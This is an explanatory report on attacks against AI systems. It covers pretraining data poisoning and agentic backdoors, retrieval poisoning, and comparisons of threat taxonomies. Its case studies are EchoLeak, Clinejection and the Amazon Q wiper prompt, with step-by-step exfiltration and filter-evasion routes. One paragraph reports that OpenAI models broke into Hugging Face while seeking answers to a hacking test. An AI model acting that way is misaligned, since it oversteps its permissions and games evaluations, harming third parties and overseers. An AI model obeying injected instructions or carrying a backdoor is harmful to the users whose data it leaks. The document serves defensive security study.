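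Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random words. The aim was to create a *backdoor* that makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase but write normally otherwise.

Poisoning worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. In smaller experiments with other backdoors, such as one that makes the model switch from English to German, success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

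Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The result shows that a large dataset doesn't dilute this kind of poison, but not that 250 documents could make a finished product harmful.

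An attacker may also want to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much random poison reduced a model's ability to predict clean text. If ε is now the poisoned share of the data, the loss of quality was roughly

*C* × ε^*a*

where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They prove that if a model responded smoothly to poison, *a* would normally be 2, so that halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, which suggests that rare but informative examples in the data play an unusually large part. Larger models were more sensitive when compared at a similar stage of training.

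### From a web page to a finished agent

Poison has to get through a developer's filters before it can affect a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for comments on public web pages:

- 3.4% of the pages they sampled had a comment section.
- 71.9% of the comments on those pages survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
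- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed a standard set of quality filters.

Multiplying these gives about 0.13%. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data, which is feasible with automated software. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments rather than posting on real sites, and AI companies may use stricter filters.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed gibberish like that used by Souly and colleagues, but about two-thirds of false claims survived. Such claims also clearly affected newly trained models. When 0.1% of the training text for a 1.3-billion-parameter model praised one company over a rival, the model went from favoring that company 52.5% of the time to 71.5%. After training as an assistant on clean data, the poisoned model favored the company only 54.0% of the time, compared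 with 51.3% for a clean model.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) got a much more lasting effect in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agents download and run a program from the attacker's website. The trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", which an Anthropic employee might include in a request without thinking about it.

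Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poison. *Demonstrations* were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the harmful command. *Declarations* were ordinary-looking documents, such as notes on a software change, that presented the link between trigger and command as fact. With declarations, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 3.2% with demonstrations. They suggest that clean training teaches an agent new ways to respond but doesn't correct its false beliefs.

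This success took around 500,000 short poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training text, which is far more than 250. With 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the agent ran the command on only 1.4% of requests. This backdoor grew stronger in larger models, whereas the bias in Graf and colleagues' experiment faded more in them. This may be because ordinary assistant training includes plenty of questions about rival products but nothing about the attacker's trigger. These models are all much smaller than leading commercial ones, so the trend could change.

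A user can set off a poisoned agent of this kind by accident, with a genuine request that contains the trigger, so the attack needs no hostile text at the time of use. Separating trusted instructions from outside data can't prevent this, because the false information is already in the model's parameters.

Poisoning the material that a system retrieves is much simpler. Suppose someone changes the refund period in a company's internal wiki from 30 days to 90. The next time a customer asks about refunds, the company's assistant looks up the page and gives the wrong answer. The attacker needs to change only one page, as long as the search finds it, and the effect is immediate. The attack is also easier to undo, since correcting the page corrects the next answer.

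### Checking whether data are true

The false invoice would still work even if a model separated instructions from data as reliably as a parameterized query does. The assistant would treat the invoice as data, find the account number in it and pay the attacker. Parameterized queries have the same limit, because a visitor can type a false address into a form and the database will store it.

Integrity labels would stop the payment, but they would also stop the assistant from paying genuine invoices, since honest and dishonest suppliers get the same label.

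To tell the two invoices apart, the company needs evidence from another source. An employee could phone the supplier at a number already on file rather than the one on the invoice. Similar checks are possible in the other cases.

| Deceiving input | Independent evidence |
|---|---|
| Invoice with a false account number | The account used for earlier payments |
| Stop sign with stickers | A map that shows the junction |
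| False satellite-navigation signal | Wheel speed and motion sensors |
| Replaced training image | A hash from when the curators made the list |
| Altered page in a company wiki | The signed policy that the page summarizes |

The evidence has to be independent of whatever the attacker controls. An attacker with an independent 10% chance of faking each of two sources has a 1% chance of faking both, but the chance is still 10% if a single trick fakes both. Two cameras on the same car film the same altered sign, and ten websites may have copied the same false claim. A second model may not be much help in checking the first if both were trained on the same poisoned pages.

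Some checks also prove less than they seem to. A matching hash shows that an image hasn't changed since someone added it to the list, but an image that was already misleading then will still pass.

Even with good evidence, designers must decide what a system should do when its sources disagree. A car could stop whenever either its camera or its map indicates a stop sign. Stickers on a mapped sign then wouldn't make the car drive through, but anyone could halt traffic by holding up a fake sign. If the car stops only when both sources agree, a fake sign won't work, but the car will drive past a real sign that isn't on the map yet.

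## How threat taxonomies draw their first division

A security team can't prepare separately for every false invoice, hostile email and altered sign, so it usually works from a *threat taxonomy*, a published scheme that sorts attacks into classes. The scheme's first division determines which attacks the team thinks of as similar. A team that sorts attacks by the stages of a break-in will treat a hostile email as the start of one, while a team that sorts by type of flaw will look for a flaw to repair.

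None of the main threat taxonomies starts by separating attacks through permitted inputs from attacks by unauthorized access. Following one incident through all of them is the easiest way to see which division each makes first.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider extract confidential data by sending an email. Researchers at Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes it step by step. The attacker has no help from inside and can't use the target company's Copilot, which is open only to signed-in employees. The attacker can only send content, but Copilot can read any mail or file that the employee it works for can read.

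1. The outsider emails an employee. The email contains instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary business request to a person. Microsoft had a classifier to catch prompt injection, but this wording got past it.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches for relevant material and puts what it finds into the model's context window, including the outsider's email.
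3. Following the email, Copilot writes the most sensitive information in its context window into the web address of an image, and includes that image in its answer. Microsoft had a filter to remove outside links from answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image. Microsoft allowed images only from a list of approved sites, so the attacker's address went through a Microsoft Teams service that was on the list and would fetch pages from elsewhere.
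5. The Teams service requests the image from the attacker's server, which records the address and the data in it.

The email also included an instruction not to mention the email, so the employee would see at most a broken image. Researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to click on anything. The employee does have to ask Copilot something that leads it to retrieve the email.

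Aim reported the flaw privately. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025, and both companies made it public on June 11. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, that the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, and that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection taking data from an AI product in real use. This is a slight overstatement, since only researchers are known to have used it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. In that attack, a phishing email got Copilot to search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. Unlike EchoLeak, the attack required the user to click the link.

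EchoLeak is a sanctioned-input attack by the three questions about writing, reading and effect. Anyone may email the employee, Copilot is supposed to read the employee's mail, and the company never agreed to release the data. Microsoft attributes the attack to "an unauthorized attacker" in its advisory. The attacker had no permission to take the data but needed none to send the email.

The attacker got around several protections, which arguably fits one of Shirey's definitions of intrusion. Pinning a tool description closes the channel to every text except the one the user approved, whereas Microsoft's classifier left the channel open to everyone and screened out what it recognized as hostile, much as a spam filter does. Evading the classifier therefore breaks a rule about content. The list of approved image sites is a harder case because it blocked every site not on it, and getting around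 it does resemble a conventional software attack. Even so, the attacker never got into Microsoft's systems or the company's, and their server only received a request.

### Stages of a break-in

ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods from the US non-profit MITRE, is probably the scheme that security teams use most. MITRE groups the methods under 15 *tactics*, each a goal of the attacker. Initial Access, near the start, means "trying to get into your network". Later tactics include gaining higher permissions, moving to other machines, collecting data and stealing it. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the section on company networks as of October 2026.

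MITRE's tactics together describe the stages of a break-in, though an attack doesn't have to include all of them. In *Initial Access*, the attacker gains a "foothold" in the network, for example through targeted phishing. EchoLeak matches the beginning and end of this sequence but very little of the middle. It starts with an email that looks like phishing and ends with the attacker obtaining data. The attacker stole no password, gained no permissions and moved to no other machine, so alarms for those stages would not have gone off.

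Alarms at the last stage can also fail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. The research agent's own servers sent the request carrying the stolen data, so it might never appear in the records of the victim's browser or company.

ATT&CK covers prompt injection. A list of changes from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group at MITRE, includes an entry on invisible characters, which attackers sometimes use to hide prompt injections in emails and documents. This entry classifies the attack by how it is concealed. The October 2026 release also added AI-specific techniques.

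### The same stages, adapted to AI

MITRE catalogues attacks on AI systems in *ATLAS* (2026), which is separate from ATT&CK. The July 2026 version has 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The catalogue is growing quickly, and one project helped add or update more than 45 techniques and 20 case studies, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026).

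One of the two new tactics in ATLAS, AI Model Access, covers more than break-ins. An attacker may have access because they got into the system that houses the model, because the model has a public interface, or because they use a product with a model inside it. Access to the physical place where a system collects its data also counts, such as a roadside where an attacker can put a sticker. ATLAS therefore includes permitted channels, but this tactic groups people who had permission with people who didn't.

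The other tactics fit input attacks less well. PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Injection*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS entry, lists prompt injection under Execution and describes it as a possible "initial access vector" that gives the attacker a foothold. MITRE defines Execution as getting attacker-controlled code to run, but in EchoLeak the attacker supplied a few sentences of English. Calling those sentences code describes the weakness fairly, since a language model may carry out whatever it reads, but the same definition would also classify every harmless email to Copilot as code.

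ATLAS also has an entry for planting hostile prompts through public-facing applications, and PromptRiskDB lists that entry under both Initial Access and Persistence. MITRE writes that invoking an agent's tools may give an attacker "increased privileges on the system". In EchoLeak, however, the outsider gained no permissions, and Copilot used only its own permissions.

Zenity Labs, a security research group, contributed a case study to ATLAS in which an employee asks Copilot for a vendor's bank details and an attacker supplies a fraudulent answer. The group describes the attacker as using Copilot like "a malicious insider" but stresses that the attack needs no compromised account, so the insider here is Copilot itself, working normally with false information.

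These metaphors matter because they affect how teams respond to an attack. After a break-in, a company resets passwords, disconnects machines and looks for whatever the intruder left behind. Resetting passwords would not have helped against EchoLeak, but deleting one email would have stopped that attempt. "Foothold" fits better if the injected text gets into an agent's memory and affects later tasks, which is one reason some researchers now describe a "promptware kill chain".

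One ATLAS entry, Retrieval Content Crafting, does distinguish between permitted and unauthorized routes. The technique consists of writing material that a system will later look up, such as a false refund policy. MITRE says the attacker can get this material into the victim's database "via cyber access, or by abusing the ingestion mechanisms" that such systems normally have. The first route is an intrusion, and the second is a sanctioned-input attack. MITRE also notes that the material can work without any prompt injection, so the entry covers content that deceives as well as content that gives commands. But the distinction between routes is only a detail within this technique, and ATLAS gives both routes the same technique number.

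### The property lost

Microsoft's STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised in 1999, is a checklist for software designers. Designers check each part of a system for six kinds of threat, each of which would violate a desirable property.

| Threat | Property lost |
|---|---|
| **S**poofing | Authenticity |
| **T**ampering | Integrity |
| **R**epudiation (being able to deny an action) | Accountability |
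| **I**nformation disclosure | Confidentiality |
| **D**enial of service | Availability |
| **E**levation of privilege | Authorization |

EchoLeak is information disclosure. A designer might also list it under elevation of privilege, since an outsider benefited from an employee's right to read files. If integrity is understood broadly, the email also tampered with Copilot's behaviour. *Trust No AI* sorts prompt injections in much the same way, using the older categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

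Sorting attacks by the security property they violate groups EchoLeak with the theft of the same files from a server. This is useful for estimating the damage, which is the same in both cases, but it can suggest the wrong defence. The usual defences against information disclosure are access control and encryption. Neither would have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot was allowed to read the files and would have received them decrypted.

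### The flaw in the software

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which MITRE also maintains, sorts the mistakes that make attacks possible. CWE-1427, improper neutralization of input used to prompt a language model, applies when developers build a prompt from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish that data from their instructions. CWE-441, whose official name includes "confused deputy", covers a program that passes on someone else's request as its own.

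Copilot's handling of the email fits the first entry. The Teams service fits the second well, since it fetched an address for an unknown outsider. EchoLeak therefore involved two confused deputies in a row, an AI model and then an ordinary web service. Microsoft could repair the web service by restricting which addresses it fetches. The model is harder to repair because language models don't yet have an equivalent of the parameterized query, the kind of dependable repair that "neutralization" suggests.

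CWE comes closer than most schemes to separating intrusion from permitted input. One of its main arrangements has ten top-level groups, including improper access control and improper neutralization. But SQL injection belongs to the neutralization group, even though it usually gets the attacker into a database that was closed to them. The groups are based on the developer's mistake, which can be the same whether or not the attacker had permission to access the system.

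### Training or use

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning started from a different question. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, divided attacks in three ways:

- A *causative* attack influences how the model is trained, while an *exploratory* attack only exploits or probes a model already in use.
- A *targeted* attack aims at particular inputs, while an *indiscriminate* one aims at any it can affect.
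- An attack on *integrity* gets something hostile classified as harmless, while an attack on *availability* causes so many errors that the system becomes useless.

Three two-way divisions give eight classes. The division between training and use separates replacing images in a training set from putting stickers on a stop sign. It doesn't separate permitted inputs from unauthorized access, since an attacker can corrupt training data either by buying an expired domain or by breaking into a server.

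Barreno and colleagues were thinking of spam filters and intrusion detectors, and their scheme fits one step of EchoLeak well. Getting a hostile email past Microsoft's classifier was an exploratory attack on integrity. The scheme doesn't cover what happened next, because it was made for systems like spam filters, which can only give a wrong answer, and Copilot could also search the employee's files.

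### What the attacker can do

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the US government's reference on the subject, treats predictive AI, such as image classifiers, separately from generative AI, such as language models. Within each, it sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are mostly losses of availability, integrity or privacy, as the OECD summarizes them. Generative AI adds misuse, which Vassilev, the report's lead author, describes as deliberately getting around the owner's technical restrictions on the system's use. An attacker's knowledge can range from every detail of a model to only its outputs.

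The capabilities are the most useful part for comparing input attacks with intrusions:

- *Training data control* means that the attacker can add or change some of the examples a model learns from. They may or may not also control the labels on those examples.
- *Test data control* means that they can alter what a predictive model sees in use, as with stickers on a sign.
- *Model control* means that they can change the model's parameters, for example by hiding a backdoor in a model and publishing it for others to use.
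- *Source code control* means that they can change the software that trains or runs the model, including any outside library it depends on.
- *Query access* means that they can send the model inputs and see what it returns.
- *Resource control* means that they can change something a generative model will read while working, such as a web page, document or email.

The last two capabilities correspond roughly to direct and indirect prompt injection, and they explain why the two attacks seem so different in practice. Query access gives an attacker feedback, which Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks relied on. It also lets people extract a developer's hidden instructions or distill a model.

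An attacker who has only resource control gets little feedback. They send the email and wait, and if no data comes back, they can't tell whether the filter caught the email, Copilot ignored it, or the employee never asked a relevant question. In the version of EchoLeak that Reddy and Gujral describe, the attacker has resource control over the victim's Copilot but no query access. An attacker who also tested the attack on their own copy of Copilot would have both capabilities, but on different systems.

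The defences also differ. A service can limit how fast each account sends queries and look for people who keep rewording the same request, but these measures don't stop an outsider who has no account. Defending against resource control requires rules about information flow instead.

### Lists of risks

Many companies use a shorter guide from OWASP, a software security non-profit, instead of a full taxonomy. The guide lists the top ten risks for applications built on language models, and its third edition came out in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency. Supply chain risks are fourth, ahead of poisoned data or models, unbounded consumption and misinformation. The last three are exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and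 mishandled output.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection ranks first in OWASP's LLM Top 10 for the third edition running, even though OWASP's contributors found relatively few recorded incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the contributors attribute the low count to a "defense effect", which seems to mean that incidents are rare because defenders work hard to prevent them. This could be right, but the count would also be low if people overrated the danger, and the ranking can't show which explanation is correct. It therefore makes more sense as the judgment of practitioners than as a measurement.

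The ten entries are also different kinds of thing. Prompt injection is a method, information disclosure is a result, and excessive agency is a design decision to give a system more power than it needs. Misinformation may involve no attacker at all. EchoLeak could go under at least four of the entries. Reddy and Gujral spread its steps over five entries in the 2023 edition, from prompt injection for the email to overreliance for the instruction not to mention it. Splitting the attack this way is useful to a company deciding who should repair what, because the people who maintain the link filter are probably not the people who decide what Copilot may read.

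Reddy and Gujral also match Copilot's retrieval of the email to "broken access control" in OWASP's separate list for websites. This older term is misleading here because Copilot had permission to read the inbox and so broke no access rule. They are actually objecting to Copilot putting a stranger's text in with internal documents, which a rule about information flow would prevent.

OWASP released its list for agents on December 9, 2025, and EchoLeak was one of the incidents behind it, according to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The list has ten more entries. They include memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and exploitation of people's trust in agents, according to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

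EchoLeak belongs under the first entry, Agent Goal Hijack. According to LatticeFlow's summary, the entry covers prompt injection, deceptive tool outputs, forged messages between agents and poisoned data, so it includes false information as well as hostile instructions. Forged messages and prompt injections are both goal hijacks if they redirect the agent, although a forged message comes from someone who had no right to send it and a prompt injection may come from someone who did. OWASP's first recommended control is to treat all natural-language input as untrusted.

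*Untrusted* is close to the idea of a sanctioned channel, but it doesn't mean the same thing as *unauthorized*. A stranger's email is authorized but untrusted, while a message from a supplier's stolen mailbox is unauthorized even though the company may well trust it. Invicti quotes the 2026 list as placing the danger "everywhere a model reads untrusted input", and on that view a developer doesn't need to know whether the writer had permission. This is sensible advice for someone building an agent, but someone investigating an incident still needs to find out whether the mailbox was stolen.

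### Several labels at once

In September 2026, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, proposed doing without a first division. After reviewing 66 studies, they describe each type of threat with four sets of labels:

*T* = ⟨*S*, *B*, *P*, *A*⟩

*S* is the part of the system affected, such as its memory or planning. *B* is the boundary the attack crosses, such as the one between an agent and its tools. *P* is the security property lost, and *A* is the arrangement of agents in which researchers have tested the attack. A threat can have several labels of each type.

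Indirect prompt injection affects an agent's reasoning and planning, and an email carrying the injection would cross the boundary between the agent and its environment. The agent loses goal integrity (pursuing the objective it was given) and trust integrity (treating information according to who supplied it). EchoLeak also belongs to a second family of threats, data leakage, which compromises confidentiality.

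Baek and colleagues explicitly decline to sort threats as exclusively "internal" or "external". A document can come in from outside, change an agent's reasoning, stay in its memory and cause an unauthorized action weeks later, and no single label describes all of that. They illustrate the point with three experiments:

| Experiment | How the attack enters | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool outputs | Whether the agent carries out the attacker's task |
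| AiTM | Messages between agents | Whether the agents give the attacker's answer |
| MAMA | Messages between agents | Whether private information leaks |

A taxonomy that sorted attacks only by boundary would group AiTM with MAMA, even though AiTM redirects behaviour and MAMA exposes secrets. Sorting only by the part affected would group AgentDojo with AiTM, even though the hostile text arrives by different routes.

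This is a good argument against relying on any single division, but the internal/external division differs from the permitted/unauthorized one. The outsider in EchoLeak has permission to send email, and an employee who sells a customer database has no permission to disclose it. The observation that one attack can include both kinds of step applies to both divisions.

The four labels also have no order, so they can't show that the email came before the leak, and none of them records permission. Baek and colleagues give the same boundary, between agent and tool or service, to stolen access tokens and to poisoned tool descriptions, although a thief takes the tokens and a supplier may simply publish the descriptions. They note in the text that "individually permitted operations may compose into an unauthorized trajectory", which describes EchoLeak well, but their notation has no symbol for such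 a trajectory.

### EchoLeak in each scheme

Most of the placements in this table follow from the schemes' definitions rather than from an official filing.

| Scheme | First division | Where EchoLeak goes | Defence this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | Attacker's aim at each stage | Initial Access, Collection, Exfiltration | Block the email and watch for data leaving the network |
| ATLAS | The same, adapted to AI | Initial Access, Execution, Exfiltration | Filter prompts and limit the agent's tools |
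| STRIDE | Property lost | Information disclosure | Access control and encryption |
| CWE | Flaw in the product | Unneutralized input to a language model, then an unintended proxy | Separate data from instructions and restrict what Teams fetches |
| Barreno and colleagues | Training or use | Use | Improve the classifier that screens email |
| NIST | Predictive or generative AI | Indirect prompt injection, using resource control to breach privacy | Limit what outside content can cause |
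| OWASP, language models | Ten ranked risks | Prompt injection, and at least three others | Filter input, remove unneeded powers and check output |
| OWASP, agents | Ten risks to agents | Agent Goal Hijack | Treat all language input as untrusted |
| Baek and colleagues | None (four sets of labels) | Instruction hijacking and data leakage | Check who supplied an instruction and where data is going |

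ATT&CK and STRIDE lead to the least helpful defences, because Microsoft already screened the email and Copilot already had permission to read the files. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside text from internal documents, basing access on where text came from, filtering input and output more strictly, and tightening the list of approved sites. A team could derive most of these measures from NIST's resource control, or from the two CWE entries together.

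### Capability and permission

Any of NIST's capabilities can belong to someone who has permission or to someone who took it.

| Capability | With permission | Without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Buying an expired domain on a dataset's list | Breaking into the server that stores the dataset |
| Test data control | Putting a poster in one's own window, facing the road | Putting stickers on a public stop sign |
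| Model control | Publishing one's own model with a hidden backdoor | Altering a developer's stored weights |
| Source code control | Proposing a harmful change that maintainers accept | Making the change with a maintainer's stolen password |
| Query access | Asking questions as an ordinary customer | Asking them with a stolen API key |
| Resource control | Emailing the office assistant | Emailing it from a supplier's stolen mailbox |

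Dividing attacks only by whether the attacker has permission groups together the buyer of an expired domain, a customer typing to a chatbot and a stranger sending an email. But the domain buyer may wait months for a model to train on the data, the customer can make hundreds of attempts in an afternoon, and the stranger may never learn why an attempt failed. A defence against one of these attackers often doesn't work against the others.

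Sorting by capability has the opposite weakness, because it groups a stranger's email with one sent from a supplier's stolen mailbox. The assistant's developer can work from the capability categories alone, but the supplier also needs to know that someone has broken into their account.

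## Attacks that combine hostile input with break-in

Attackers can combine permitted inputs with unauthorized access. Some start with a message that anyone may send and end up with stolen passwords. Others break in first to plant text for an AI model to read. To classify such an attack, it helps to go through its steps in order and find the first one the attacker had no permission to take.

### The promptware kill chain

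A *kill chain* describes an attack as a series of stages, which helps defenders see where they could stop it. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to prompt injection in *The Promptware Kill Chain*. They call prompts that make an AI application behave like malware *promptware*. They argue that the usual comparison with SQL injection understates the danger, because SQL injection mostly affects a single database, while a hostile prompt can exploit anything the application has permission to use.

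They reviewed 36 attacks and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, and they divide a promptware attack into seven stages:

1. In *initial access*, hostile text enters the model's context window, for example from an email or a web page.
2. In *privilege escalation*, the text gets the model to do something it would normally refuse, which most people call jailbreaking. The attacker can skip this stage if the model would do what they want anyway.
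3. In *reconnaissance*, the text makes the model find out which files, tools and other agents it can reach. Only one of the 36 attacks included this stage, since attackers usually write for a product they already know.
4. In *persistence*, the text stays somewhere the model will read it again. A hostile email takes effect whenever a search retrieves it. An instruction in an assistant's long-term memory enters every later conversation.
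5. In *command and control*, the model keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker, who can then change the goal of the attack. Two of the 36 attacks did this. In one, from October 2024, instructions saved in ChatGPT's memory made it check GitHub pages for new orders.
6. In *lateral movement*, the text spreads to other agents, programs or people. In a March 2024 demonstration called Morris II, an email assistant copied the hostile text into the messages it sent, so that the recipients' assistants would do the same.
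7. In *actions on objective*, the attacker gets what they wanted, such as stolen data, a payment or control of someone's smart-home devices.

Most of these names come from break-ins, but an attacker can go through nearly the whole chain without one. In the office example, the hostile email persists because employees keep their mail, and the assistant could pass the text on to colleagues because it is allowed to write to them. "Privilege escalation" is the most misleading name. Brodt and colleagues explain that it refers to what the model will do, not to an account's permissions.

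If an agent can run programs, hostile text may get it to run the attacker's own. The attacker then has some control of the machine and may no longer need the model, so an attack that began through permitted input has become an intrusion. Five of the 36 attacks ended this way. In at least two of them, the program was conventional malware, which set up its own connection to the attacker and a way to stay on the machine. Brodt and colleagues point out that this can begin a second kill chain that doesn't involve prompts.

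None of the three attacks from 2023 had more than three stages, whereas 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026 had four or five. No attack had more than five. Brodt and colleagues see this as evidence that prompt injection is evolving into malware. The trend is good evidence of what attackers could do, but weak evidence of how they usually operate. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, and most of these were demonstrations by researchers, who have a reason to publish something more elaborate than the last demonstration. They also count stages generously. EchoLeak has four stages in their table, partly because they count an email waiting in an inbox as persistence.

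### From a GitHub issue to a stolen publishing key

Cline is an open-source coding agent. Its developers keep the code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an *issue*, a public message that reports a problem. On December 21, 2025, they added a bot that used Claude to read and respond to each new issue. The bot could run commands on the temporary machine it ran on.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found that this let a stranger take over Cline's releases, and described how in *Clinejection* (2026). The table lists each step of the attack, with what Cline's developers had agreed to in the middle column and the technical checks in the last.

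| Step | Did the attacker have permission? | Did the software allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker opens an issue with instructions in its title | Yes | Yes |
| The bot reads the title and starts installing a package the attacker has prepared | Yes, since the bot was there to read issues and could install software | Yes |
| The installation runs the attacker's program on the bot's machine | **No: permission first exceeded here** | Yes |
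| The program replaces files in a store that Cline's automated jobs share | No | Yes |
| A nightly job loads those files, and the attacker's program copies its publishing keys | No | Yes |
| The attacker publishes a release with one of the keys | No | Yes |

Cline's developers had invited strangers to write to the bot, but not to run programs on its machine, so the attack became an intrusion at the third step. No technical check detected the change because the bot could run commands, every automated job could write to the shared store, the nightly job needed the keys, and the site that distributes the software accepted a valid key.

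Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) confirms that this path existed. The developers had limited the bot to reading the code and writing on issues, but this precaution was not enough because the shared store connected the bot to the release process.

Khan reported the weakness privately on January 1, 2026, and tried several more times to reach the company. He got no useful reply and disclosed it publicly on February 9. Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes.

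By then, someone else had probably used it. *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise* (Raptor is a forensic tool) traces the attack to a January 28 issue whose title closely matched one Khan had used in testing. Khan had tested only on his own copy of the project, but that copy was public. He also noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly job between January 31 and February 3, which looked like signs of tampering. The dates and the matching title are strong circumstantial evidence that someone exploited the bot. In his original post, though, Khan called the bot the most obvious route but wasn't certain of it, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) says only that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited it.

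After removing the bot, Cline tried to replace its keys but deleted the wrong one for npm, a site that distributes JavaScript software. Cline checked a management page that showed no active keys, but the page didn't list the stolen one. On February 10, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have working keys. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that none of the old keys worked anymore.

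On February 17, someone used the surviving key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program that users hadn't asked for. The version was available for about eight hours. OSV's advisory, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), lists the severity as low and notes that Cline's extensions for code editors were unaffected. The harm was small because the attacker chose to install a legitimate program, but they could have used the same key to deliver malware to everyone who installed that version.

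Removing the bot on February 9 closed the input route, but the attacker had a working key for another eight days. A team that treated the incident only as prompt injection would have had no reason to replace the keys. If the team had treated it only as key theft, it might have left the bot running, and the bot could have leaked the new keys.

### From a stolen token to a planted prompt

The July 2025 attack on the coding assistant Amazon Q used a break-in to plant hostile text. The assistant is available as an extension for a popular code editor. Its source code is on GitHub, where anyone may propose a change through a *pull request*.

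A build service called CodeBuild automatically ran the code in proposed changes. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, explained in a bulletin on the service that an attacker had used this process to copy an access token from the build machine's memory. The token should have had narrow permissions but could write to the extension's repository. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the attacker used the token to add malicious code, which an automatic process then included in version 1.84.0.

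A hacker added a prompt to the Amazon Q extension for VS Code that instructed an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The hacker claimed to be exposing Amazon's "security theater". They said they submitted the pull request on July 13, and Amazon released the altered version on July 17, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, though not all of them would have received this version. AWS found that a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running.

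The attacker first exceeded their permission by copying the token. Anyone could submit a pull request, and CodeBuild was meant to run the submitted code, so running a stranger's program was permitted here, whereas in Cline's case it was the first unauthorized step. The attacker then wrote to the repository, also without authorization, and there was no hostile text for an AI model to read until that point.

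The attacker had no right to put that text in the extension, so it wasn't a sanctioned input. It would also have got past many defences against prompt injection. Even an agent that treats web pages and emails as untrusted has to trust its own developer's software, and an integrity label based on a text's source would have marked this prompt as Amazon's. Narrower permissions for the token would have kept the prompt out. AWS also advises customers not to run changes from untrusted contributors automatically.

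Both attackers started with a permitted submission to a public project, and both stole a credential from an automated job. The Cline attacker used the AI model to get in, while the Amazon Q attacker meant the model to do the damage. Khan argues that AI agents give outsiders an easier way into release systems that they previously could reach only by harder routes, such as contributing code. The Amazon Q attacker used one of those older routes.

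In a third type of attack, no outsider breaks in or supplies hostile input. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to an internal test of hacking ability.

### Counting hostile text on the web

Case studies can't show how common each route is. Several groups have tried to measure how much hostile text is already on the web.

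Google researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known patterns of prompt injection, then used Google's Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms, according to SecurityWeek. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* puts the archive at 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Many of the first hits were research papers and articles about prompt injection. The genuine injections included pranks, attempts to improve a site's search ranking, notes to keep AI agents away, and helpful guidance for them.

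A small number of pages were written to make an agent send out private data. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying it "did not observe significant amounts of advanced attacks". Malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to a summary on daily.dev (2026). Without the underlying totals, it is unclear whether this means a few more pages or many more.

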